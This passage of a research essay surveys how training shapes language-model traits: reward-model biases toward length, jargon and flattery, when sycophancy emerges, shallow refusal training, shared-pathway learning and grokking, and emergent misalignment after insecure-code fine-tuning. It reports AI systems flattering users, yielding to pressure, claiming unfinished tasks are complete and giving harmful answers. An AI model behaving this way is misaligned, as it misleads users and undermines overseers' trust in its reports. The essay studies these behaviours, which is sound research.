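Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the original ones in 56% to 64% of comparisons, about as often as they preferred models trained on the full reward. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain this result. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT or RLCD model and took the longest, the answers were longer than those from the length-trained models, but the judges liked them less. Training for length, with a penalty for drifting too far from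 the original model, evidently changed more than the number of words.

To find out why reward models depend on length, the researchers tracked each training pair over several passes through the data (epochs). The models scored the two answers in most pairs about equally throughout. When they strongly preferred one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether or not that preference was correct. This fits the idea that a few easy pairs dominate learning, but the researchers left out the first epoch to reduce noise, so the analysis cannot show that the models learned to favour length in their first training steps.

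*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An older model did no better than chance at choosing between the concise correct answer and the incorrect one, which were similar in length, but it often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded.

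Models can therefore learn to treat either longer or shorter answers as better, depending on the preference data. Length remains a cue for language models trained on such data. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that preference fine-tuning made answers substantially longer and that length predicted which answers people preferred. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which answers also grew longer when a checklist, rather than a reward model learned from preferences, determined the reward. Checklist items that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of these items.

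### Lists, jargon and flattery

Long answers tend to differ from short ones in more than length, so comparing ordinary answers can't isolate what a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness, one at a time. A second rewrite produced a comparison answer without the exaggeration, so that the two wouldn't differ merely because one had been rewritten. For each feature, they used 100 pairs to compare the choices of four reward models and three language models used as judges with the majority verdicts of three people per pair.

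The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, exaggeration correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices.

The reward models had learned from human preferences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the models' training pairs. Raters had preferred the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer used a list or similar formatting, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Small imbalances like these are enough to give a model a consistent signal in favor of a surface feature. In the controlled comparisons, people also liked structured answers, so the reward models' preference for structure mostly matched theirs. The jargon result is clearer evidence of a surface habit, because the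 models learned a preference from the training data that people did not show when jargon was the only thing added.

Flattery fits the pattern less well. People chose the flattering rewrite about 50% of the time, reward models chose it slightly less often, and language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge to label preference pairs could therefore introduce flattery that human raters would not have rewarded.

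Fein and colleagues found a similar difference between simple and complicated biases. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Removing a single direction from the network's activations greatly reduced this bias and the bias involving length, but it did not work well for sycophancy or for the models' preference for the writing styles of particular language models. If a bias that one direction can capture is also easier to learn, the biases involving length and confident wording should appear early, but there is less reason to expect sycophancy to.

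In a poorly built preference set, surface features can predict almost perfectly which answer is preferred. If one language model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, any verbal tic that distinguishes the two could separate nearly all the pairs. Gradient starvation would then leave little signal for learning quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared DPO on data from a single pair of models and from a larger pool. It found that the training measures developed substantially differently, and attributed this to surface signals that let a model separate the pairs better without improving its answers.

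### Which traits come first

These studies show what models learned to prefer, but they provide little evidence about when the models learned it. Im and Li studied the order of learning directly, using statements that express a personality trait or a belief, such as agreeableness or support for utilitarianism. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" when asked whether it would say a statement that fit a given trait, and "No" when the statement went against it. Each trait had 500 statements of each kind.

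Before training, the researchers measured the distance between the network's average representations of the two kinds of statement. They call this distance the trait's distinguishability, and it serves as a measure of availability. In tests on five traits, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable traits, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network. The pattern also held in Mistral-7B, another language model.

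Their analysis explains why one trait can get ahead of another when a model trains on both. If bᵢ is the difference between the two averages for trait *i*, the first update is proportional to the mean of all *m* differences,

b̄ = (1/m) Σ bᵢ,

and the improvement on trait *i* is proportional to b̄ · bᵢ. Suppose one trait has the difference (3, 0) and another has (0, 1). The mean is (1.5, 0.5), so the first trait improves by 4.5 units and the second by 0.5, a ratio of nine. If the second trait's difference is (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is just as distinguishable but overlaps with the first. It now improves by 1.7 units, compared with 5.7 for the first trait, so the ratio falls to 3.4. A trait that is hard to distinguish can therefore still improve quickly if it shares a direction with an easier one.

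This is good evidence that preference fine-tuning learns available distinctions first. It doesn't show that surface traits are learned before deeper ones, since all the traits were of the same general kind and the models only had to answer yes or no. When Im and Li reversed the labels, models already trained on the original preferences learned the reversed ones faster than the base model did, which counts against a strong form of persistence. DPO had pushed the two kinds of statement further apart, which made them easier to relabel.

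For sycophancy, researchers have followed the trait through whole training pipelines. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of three to eight billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One benchmark counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. Another counted how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and a third measured social sycophancy, such as validating a user who had behaved badly. These are the averages across the three models:

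| | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference fine-tuning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference fine-tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score after supervised fine-tuning, before preference fine-tuning began. Most of the sycophancy in these models was therefore already present, rather than learned in the first steps of preference fine-tuning.

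Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because more advanced models that had been through preference fine-tuning wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. Imitation alone can also have a strong effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which supervised fine-tuning on warmer conversations, with no preference stage, increased agreement with users' false beliefs by about 40% across five models.

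Counting changed answers can also overstate how much a model defers to the user, since some models change their answers even when the user hasn't disagreed. To control for this, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave a model a short moral story and wrote its first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. At one point in pretraining, OLMo-3 7B had a 46% chance of reversing the verdict even after the neutral remark.

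Huang and Cai subtracted this effect and applied the test to 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. In most lines, the tendency to yield appeared before supervised or preference fine-tuning. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of a reversal under disagreement rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction data to late pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. All the later training changed it by a median of 0.11, up in some models and down in others.

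What a model learns in reinforcement learning still depends on the reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tracked sycophancy over 1,000 steps in 40 runs, half of which emphasised a particular value and half of which suppressed one. By the end, sycophancy was above the neutral baseline in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value and below it in all 20 that suppressed one, though the differences for individual runs were mostly within the margin of error. Testing whether surface habits are learned first would require comparing sycophancy with a trait such as accuracy at closely spaced points within preference fine-tuning. Neither this study nor the two that tracked sycophancy through whole pipelines made that comparison.

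### Safety training and the opening words

Refusals are the clearest case of a surface habit. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

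The base model had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely. This seems to be what happened. Qi and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities before and after safety training and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens of a reply than later.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* through the same 1 − *p* factor that causes gradient starvation. If a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the signal from supervised fine-tuning is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the model might give a later token a probability of 0.95, which leaves a signal of 0.05. They proved that learning concentrates on the early tokens when the later ones are nearly certain.

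In the two models measured, later tokens were much more predictable than the first few, but their probabilities were still only around 0.5. At that level, later tokens still provide a substantial signal, and there are many more of them. Part of that signal may only teach the model which of several equivalent wordings to use. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the concentration on early tokens. They influence every later prediction, so they receive learning signal from more parts of the loss.

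Developers' choices also affect how deep the training goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presented the training pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A model with shallow behaviour may still recognise harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguished harmful content more clearly as a reply went on, provided the researchers read them at the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn. Like the map that Arghal and colleagues found in their grid-walking agent, this information did not fully control the model's behaviour. A model trying to prevent harm would use the information wherever in the reply it appeared,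 whereas a habit of opening with certain words works only at the beginning.

### A habit of pleasing or a goal of approval

The refusal opening is the closest of these traits to a narrow reflex, since certain requests trigger it and it acts mainly at the start of a reply. Long answers, lists and flattery appear across many subjects. Preference data can teach these traits broadly from the start, because pairs about cooking and contract law both reward them. These results therefore give some support to the idea that models learn easy surface traits first, but not to the idea that dispositions start out narrow.

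They also do not show that the traits are heuristics. Sycophancy could be an early form of a broad goal, winning approval. That one goal would explain why a model writes at length, sounds confident and agrees with the user, since raters have liked all three. It would also explain the finding in *PRISM-X* that fine-tuning amplified the traits people rewarded, including sycophancy and a tendency to seek a relationship with the user.

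Some evidence suggests a shared mechanism. Yang and colleagues found one direction in each model's activations that distinguished agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. Adding this direction while the models answered 20 new open-ended prompts raised SmolLM3's average sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. OLMo 3's score hardly changed. A shared direction could reflect a goal, but it would also be present if the model had a habit of agreeing in many contexts.

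A collection of habits better explains other results. Between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the models that Yang and colleagues studied became less likely to abandon correct answers but much more likely to agree with opinions and validate users. Growing skill at factual questions might explain the difference. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, is harder to explain because it came during a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than approval.

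Huang and Cai also recorded how strongly each model yielded on each of 240 stories. They tried to predict a released model's pattern from other checkpoints, after allowing for the verdicts it changed without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from its own checkpoint after preference fine-tuning removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. The user applied the same pressure in every story, so a simple goal of pleasing the user would not obviously make two such models yield on different stories. But they might share that goal and differ in how strongly they weigh it against their moral judgements.

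Researchers could distinguish the two readings by testing cases where agreeing with the user would not earn approval. They could tell the model who will judge its answer and what that person wants, then check whether it answers as the judge wants or still agrees with the user.

| Test | Habit of agreeing | Goal of winning approval |
|---|---|---|
| A user states a false opinion | Agrees | Agrees |
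| The same user, but a teacher who holds the opposite view will grade the answer | Agrees with the user | Sides with the teacher |
| The user states no opinion, but will be pleased to hear that an unfinished task is complete | Reports that it is unfinished | Claims that it is complete |
| Researchers alter the activations that predict the judge's reaction | Does not change its answer | Changes its answer to suit the new prediction |

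The teacher test also needs a version in which the teacher is wrong, because otherwise an honest model and one seeking approval would give the same answer. A language model might also side with the teacher because that response is likely in text about examinations, or it could have a separate habit of claiming success. Habits would be a harder way to explain consistent results across unfamiliar judges and unfamiliar ways of pleasing them, especially if editing the model's prediction of a judge's reaction also changed its answer.

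Researchers would need to run these tests on checkpoints from throughout supervised and preference fine-tuning. If early checkpoints agreed with the user regardless of who was judging, and later ones gave the answers the judge preferred, the model would have learned a broad habit of agreement before the goal of winning approval. If the model instead matched the judge's preferences as soon as it could infer them, its early sycophancy might have been a less capable pursuit of the same goal.

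## How shared structure can make a broad objective cheap

Preference data can teach an assistant a broad trait from the start, and a broad objective might be learned before narrow heuristics for the same reason. The robot could pursue tidiness through a shared pathway, a part of its network that is used in many situations and so receives learning signal in all twenty kinds of room. That pathway could learn sooner than the parts that put red balls in boxes in nurseries, even if its task is harder to learn.

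### The neural race reduction

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out this advantage for gated deep linear networks. Each route through such a network only multiplies and adds, as in the two-layer network that Saxe had earlier solved with McClelland and Ganguli. Gates switch routes on or off depending on the input, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions while each route stays simple enough to analyse.

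In their main example, a network receives input from *M* sources and produces *M* kinds of output. Each task connects one source to one output, so there are *M*² tasks. Each source has its own input weights and each output its own output weights, but all the tasks share the hidden weights in between.

The gradient for any set of weights adds up contributions from every route that passes through it. If the network trains on all the tasks, *M* of them use a given source's input weights, while all *M*² use the hidden weights. Let B₁ be the strength of a feature in the input weights, which the analysis assumes to be the same in the output weights, and let B₂ be its strength in the hidden weights. Training then follows

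τ dB₁/dt = (1/M) B₂B₁ (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D).

Here *S* measures how strongly the feature's input and output patterns vary together, *D* measures how much the input varies, and τ sets the speed of training. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. The factor of 1/*M* appears only in the first equation, because each input weight is used in only one *M*th of the tasks.

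These equations keep *M*B₁² − B₂² constant throughout training. If all the weights start close to zero, it stays close to zero, so B₂ ends up about √*M* times as large as B₁. With 20 sources and *S* = *D*, the input and output weights finish at 0.61 and the hidden weights at 2.71, which is 4.5 times as large. Simulated networks that started from small random weights came close to these predictions, particularly for strong features.

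The hidden layer could also hold a separate solution for each task. To compare the alternatives, Saxe and colleagues let *P* be the number of tasks that pass through each hidden pathway, from 1 (no sharing) to *M*² (full sharing):

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁ (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D).

Both rates rise with *P*. If *M* is 20 and all the weights start at the same tiny value, these equations imply that separate pathways take about 65 times as long to grow as a fully shared one. When one network contains both kinds, they are in a neural race to remove the same error, and the shared pathway removes most of it before the separate ones have grown. Gradient starvation is usually used to explain why early heuristics block broader learning, but here it hinders the narrow solutions.

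A network with a shared representation can handle a combination of source and output it never trained on, as long as it has trained on each in other combinations. In simulations with ten sources and ten outputs, the network reliably learned the shared solution once each source had been trained with about 40% of the outputs. With fewer, it made large errors on the untrained combinations.

The initial weights also have to be small. A network that starts with large random weights already responds to so many features that it can fit its training tasks without changing its internal representations much. Saxe and colleagues found that such networks did well on the combinations they had trained on and failed on the rest. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, a 2025 analysis of a network with two hidden neurons, shows that the balance of the starting weights matters too, because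 certain imbalances lead the neurons to specialise instead of sharing work.

### From built-in gates to learned ones

Saxe and colleagues tested their conclusions on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each source was a different transformation of the images, such as a rotation, and each output was a different shuffling of the class labels. This gave up to 10,000 tasks for the digits and 1,600 for the photographs. Once training included about 40% of the combinations, accuracy on the untrained ones was nearly as good as on the trained ones, but again only with small initial weights. A version with a mild nonlinearity needed about 25%.

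The photographs had first passed through a network trained on the same data set, so the shared pathway didn't have to learn to process raw images. The researchers had also built in one hidden layer that all the tasks shared, and set the gates themselves. The robot's network would have to learn on its own which computations it can use in several rooms.

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary ReLU networks, which learn their own gates. The network was given an object's name and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. One might expect the network to form a general part and three specialised parts, each active in a single context.

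The network formed one common pathway that was always active and three others that were each active in two of the three contexts. These three corrected one another's mistakes, and no neuron responded in only one context. Jarvis and colleagues showed, partly by proof and partly by simulating the last remaining candidates, that this arrangement reduces the loss faster than any other the network could implement. With four or five contexts, each pathway other than the common one was active in all but one context, so sharing increased with the number of contexts.

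The timing is the best evidence here that broad learning can come first. In a network with two hidden layers, the common pathway formed at around epoch 500 and the contextual ones only at around epoch 12,000. But the common pathway learned the average answer across contexts, and the researchers had included properties that every context shared. A robot could do the equivalent by learning to pick up whatever is on the floor in every room, which would be a broad heuristic that doesn't predict outcomes.

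Tasks can also share some of a network's processing without sharing the way decisions are made. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained one network on five related arithmetic tasks with a penalty that favoured few connections. Weights in the earlier layers tended to serve several tasks, while those in deeper layers more often served one. A robot that developed in this way might use the same weights to recognise toys, cups and paper in every room, but follow different rules in each room when deciding what to do with them.

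### A threshold for the tidying robot

The robot can illustrate how much availability a shared objective could lack and still come first. Suppose its *N* kinds of room are equally common. A heuristic for one kind of room receives signal in 1/*N* of sessions, while a shared objective receives it in all of them. Let *A* be the objective's relative availability, meaning how fast it would grow compared with a heuristic if both received the same signal. The objective grows at rate *A* and each heuristic at rate 1/*N*, so the objective leads when

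A > 1/N.

For twenty kinds of room, the threshold is 5%, so the objective could be nearly twenty times as hard to extract as "red things go in the chest" and still have the advantage.

The next table shows how long this takes if each disposition starts at a millionth of its full size and follows the two-layer learning curve, du/dt = 2ru(1 − u), where *r* is its growth rate. The calculation leaves out competition for the same error.

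| Relative availability of the objective | Objective half learned | Each room's heuristic half learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 691 | 138 |
| 5% | 138 | 138 |
| 10% | 69 | 138 |
| 50% | 14 | 138 |

Adding more kinds of room delays when the heuristics are learned but doesn't change when the objective is learned. With a hundred equally common kinds, the threshold falls to 1%. This suggests that varied training favours broad dispositions if the new rooms reward the same objective and call for different heuristics.

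Nobody has measured *A* for a real objective, however, and the calculation relies on three assumptions that may be false.

One assumption is that the objective starts receiving signal as soon as any part of it grows. But comparing outcomes requires a prediction of what each action will do, a judgement of how tidy the result would be, and a connection from that judgement to the choice of action. If any of these is missing, the other two are useless. The growth curves for deeper networks give a rough estimate of how much this slows learning, since there too every layer has to grow before the output changes. If the objective learns like a three-layer feature and the heuristics like two-layer ones, the objective takes about 14 times as long to learn from the same signal. With twenty rooms, it would then have to be 72% as available as a heuristic to come first, up from 5%. With four layers, it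 takes about 72 times as long and would have to be 3.6 times as available.

Parity tasks are a clear example of this dependence between parts. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, and knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the answer. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) combines such tasks, with some examples requiring the parity of three bits and others the parity of six bits made up of two groups of three. A network trained only on the six-bit examples would get no training signal for learning one group first. Adding three-bit examples provides a signal for each group separately, and the network can later use what it learned in the six-bit task. Training might provide separate signals for the parts of a planner in the same way.

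The calculation also assumes that the error lasts long enough for the objective to form. Suppose *A* is 2%. By the time the twenty heuristics are half learned, the objective has grown from a millionth to about one four-thousandth of its full size. If the heuristics are then fully learned and earn all the reward, the objective stops growing and may never form, even though it would have been useful in every room.

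In practice, some kinds of room are more common than others. If kitchens make up 40% of sessions and the other nineteen kinds share the rest equally, the kitchen heuristic grows at a rate of 0.4 and each of the others at about 0.03. The kitchen heuristic is half learned at time 17, and an objective with *A* at 10% comes second. If the kitchen heuristic removes all the kitchen error at time 17, the objective still gets signal from the other 60% of sessions and is half learned at about 104, while the other heuristics would not be half learned until 219. Depending on the mixture of rooms, the robot could learn one heuristic, then the objective, and then hardly any further heuristics.

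A room that appears often in training may also dominate the shared pathway. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) analyses a single neuron trained on two unrelated tasks, one of which supplies 90% of the examples. Each common example turns the neuron towards the common task, and its alignment with the rare task decays exponentially until a rare example turns it back. On average, the neuron drifts towards the common task. With two neurons, each task gets its own. A small shared pathway trained mostly in kitchens might therefore learn a kitchen routine and apply it everywhere. A larger network would have space for separate heuristics for the rarer rooms.

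### Counting parameters and counting pathways

The low-hanging-fruit prior favours heuristics because fewer parameters have to be right before a heuristic works. Pathway counting favours the objective because more situations train its parameters. The two arguments conflict because they are based on different quantities. How long learning takes depends on how many parameters have to be right, how often training pushes them in that direction, and how they combine.

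Suppose a heuristic has ten parameters, each with two possible values, and works only if all ten are right at once. Finding it takes up to 1,024 guesses. If the heuristic applies in one kind of room out of twenty, only one session in twenty tests a guess, so the search takes up to 20,480 sessions. Every session tests a guess at the broad objective. With 14 parameters, the objective takes at most 16,384 sessions and is found first, but with 15 it takes up to 32,768 and is found second. Applying in twenty kinds of room therefore makes up for only four extra parameters, and applying in a thousand would make up for nine.

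Now suppose each parameter receives a training signal independently of the others and takes one suitable session to set. The heuristic needs ten nursery sessions, and it takes 200 sessions in all to get them. The objective could have up to 199 parameters and still be learned first.

| How the parameters combine | Largest objective that beats a ten-parameter heuristic, with twenty rooms |
|---|---|
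| All must be right together | 14 parameters |
| Each helps by itself | 199 parameters |

The main question is whether an objective can be built from parts that are useful on their own. Real gradient training falls somewhere between these extremes.

Jarvis and colleagues give a small example in which learning speed outweighs simplicity. They trained a network on four points that it could separate with either one flat cut or a more complicated, four-part boundary. The network behaved like whichever solution was faster to learn. As they narrowed the gap that the flat cut had to pass through, the network switched to the complicated boundary, even though the flat cut would still have separated the points perfectly.

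### When one general rule competes with thousands of memories

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provide a closer test because researchers can vary the number of narrow answers a network would have to learn. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a small transformer a list of 100 items with labels, followed by one of those items without its label. The network could memorise the label of every item in the training set, or find the item earlier in the list and copy its label. Copying also works for items that were not in the training set.

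The network memorised when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more. Near that threshold, among networks that differed only in random seed, some memorised, others learned to copy, and few did something in between.

A natural explanation would be that the network had run out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy found that the speed of learning explained the switch better. In their simplified model, copying depends on two quantities: β, which sets how sharply the network picks out the matching item, and *w*, which sets how much weight it gives to the label it finds there. With *n* items in the list, these grow at the rates

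dw/dt = (c₁/n)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/n) w e^β.

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on memorisation. *w* and β both start close to zero, so copying improves very slowly at first and then appears suddenly. Meanwhile, memorisation lowers c₁. If the network memorises everything before copying appears, c₁ reaches zero and copying never develops. More items slow down memorisation, which gives copying enough time to develop.

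This result supports both the case for a shared objective and the objection that heuristics may remove the error first. The general rule has parts that must develop together and it starts slowly, but the system still learns it over the narrow answers when there are enough of them, in this case about 10,000. An item and its label are much simpler than a set of responses for a kitchen, so the figure doesn't carry over to rooms, but it suggests that twenty rooms might be far too few.

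A more complex experiment shows that a network may not keep the general solution it learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of ten symbols. The chance of each next symbol depended on the current one, according to a table that the experimenters drew from a fixed set for each sequence. A network could identify the table from the sequence and recall it from memory, or it could count which symbols had followed which in that sequence, a method that works for any table.

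All the networks began with a crude rule that predicts each symbol by how common it has been in the sequence so far. This rule is broad because it applies to every table. Networks trained on few tables then memorised them. Networks trained on more than a certain number moved directly from the crude rule to the accurate general method, and the time they took didn't depend on the number of tables.

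When the number of tables was between that number and a second, higher threshold, networks learned the general method and later replaced it with memorised tables. The time the general method lasted was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the second threshold, so halving the distance made it last about four times as long. Above the second threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect a network to keep the general method indefinitely, because it can no longer store and retrieve the tables reliably.

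In these networks, the broad solution came before the narrow one, contrary to the heuristics-first argument. This doesn't refute the argument for goals, because the networks only predicted symbols and chose no actions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes a similar replacement to the kind of trade-off between performance and complexity that Elliott and colleagues studied in reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows which measure of complexity to use for deep learning in general. Until somebody does, researchers can't use this trade-off to predict whether a particular objective or a particular set of heuristics will come first.

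### Late replacement

Even if a network learns heuristics first, a broad solution may replace them later. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network fits all its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to get those right too. Since the network already answers every training example correctly, something other than errors on those examples must drive the change.

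Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking, a network's delayed shift from memorising to generalising, to weight decay. Weight decay is a penalty that continually shrinks the network's weights. They suppose the network contains a memorising circuit and a general one, both of which give correct answers in training. The general circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning it needs smaller weights to give an equally confident answer. Once the general circuit begins to grow, training can lower the penalty without losing confidence by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one.

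The memorising circuit must store more with every new example, while the general circuit already handles new examples. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on modular addition. They forced some networks to memorise by giving them random labels, and compared these with networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit. As the data set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce equally confident answers, while the general ones did not.

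The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked would lose its ability to answer new examples if it continued training on too small a subset of its data, because memorising would again become the more efficient solution. Nobody had reported this effect before, and the researchers found it in their experiments. The loss set in sharply below a certain data set size, which was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicted. In a third test, they trained 200 networks close to the critical size, and at least six ended up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy.

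Suppose the robot's heuristics for each kind of room add one unit to the total of its squared weights, while a tidiness objective adds eight units however many kinds of room it covers. With five kinds of room, the heuristics add three fewer units than the objective. With twenty, the objective adds twelve fewer units than the heuristics, so weight decay would favour replacing them even if they already earned full reward. If the robot's makers then trained it only in kitchens, kitchen heuristics would be enough and would add only one unit, so the objective could disappear again.

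The memorising circuit may not vanish when a general circuit replaces it. In a simple model by Varma and colleagues, whether it does depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose the general circuit needs half the weight of the memorising one to produce the same output. If output grows in proportion to the weights, the combination with the lowest weight penalty takes 80% of its output from the general circuit and 20% from the memorising one. If doubling the weights makes the output eight times as large, as in a three-layer network without biases, using the general circuit alone gives the lowest penalty.

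Later work clarified how weight size affects grokking. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proved that after memorisation, training in effect shrinks a network's weights while keeping its fit to the training data, at least when the learning rate and weight decay are extremely small. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) described experiments that held the overall size of a network's weights fixed during training. The network grokked at every size tested, but each 10% increase roughly doubled the time it took. In a second type of network, the same increase multiplied the time by about 4.5. Larger weights therefore delayed the general solution without preventing it, though the effect changed when the network included layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in language models.

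Weight decay isn't essential for grokking either. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without it in networks whose weights kept growing, so weights don't have to shrink for grokking to happen. This is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, because a network without weight decay can keep increasing its confidence, which enlarges its weights whichever circuit it uses. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient training by itself also favors efficient circuits, but less strongly.

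The account applies less clearly to heuristics than to memories. Truong and Truong (2026) extend it to shortcuts in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, arguing that networks can rely on them for hundreds of epochs before weight decay slowly moves the networks to solutions with smaller weights. This requires the shortcut to have larger weights than the solution that replaces it. But a shortcut based on a highly available cue, such as the brightness of a room, often needs only very small weights, in which case weight decay would help preserve it. Twenty separate heuristics might together need larger weights than one objective, but a few rules that each cover many rooms might not.

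Such intermediate rules would also make the shift from heuristics to an objective less abrupt. Varma and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement in grokking to the absence of any circuit between memorisation and the full solution. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. A robot might first learn responses for single rooms, then rules for groups of rooms, and then an objective, with no single point at which the objective replaced the heuristics.

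### A goal that keeps its heuristics

An agent may be able to have both a broad objective and heuristics. Hebbar, an alignment researcher, has described a model in which the agent can use learned heuristics as means to a higher-level goal, and reason explicitly when they are unlikely to serve it.

Suppose the robot takes five seconds to plan a movement and chooses correctly 98% of the time. When it relies on habit, it takes half a second and chooses correctly 99% of the time in familiar situations, which make up 95% of cases, but only 60% of the time in unfamiliar ones.

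| Method | Correct movements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Habits only | 97.1% | 0.5 seconds |
| Planning only | 98.0% | 5 seconds |
| Habits in familiar situations, planning elsewhere | 99.0% | 0.7 seconds |

Training that rewards both accuracy and speed puts little pressure on the robot to discard its heuristics once it has an objective. The robot may even add new ones, since after planning the same movement many times, it can learn to make that movement without planning. A finished agent with thousands of heuristics could therefore have learned most of them either before or after its objective.

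The combination depends on the robot recognising when a habit no longer serves the goal. The robot would need to learn this too, and in the invented figures above it never makes a mistake. If it mistook half of the unfamiliar situations for familiar ones, its accuracy would fall to 98.0%, the same as that of a robot that plans every movement, though it would still be much faster.

Behaviour in familiar rooms is also harder to interpret when habits and a broad goal coexist. A robot that carries red balls to the toy chest could be following an independent habit, or it could be using that habit because it leads to a tidy room. Nailing the chest shut where the robot can see it would help to tell these apart.

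## When fine-tuning a language model changes a broad trait first

Pretraining gives a language model many concepts that apply across subjects, so fine-tuning may change its behaviour everywhere more easily than in one subject. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts behaving harmfully in many others. Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the resulting behaviours, none of which appeared in the training examples.

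The model's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

If narrow dispositions were always easier to learn, the model should have learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey did not foresee the broader change. To find out why it happens, the researchers built a model with only the narrow fault and compared it with the broadly changed one.

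### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of new medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

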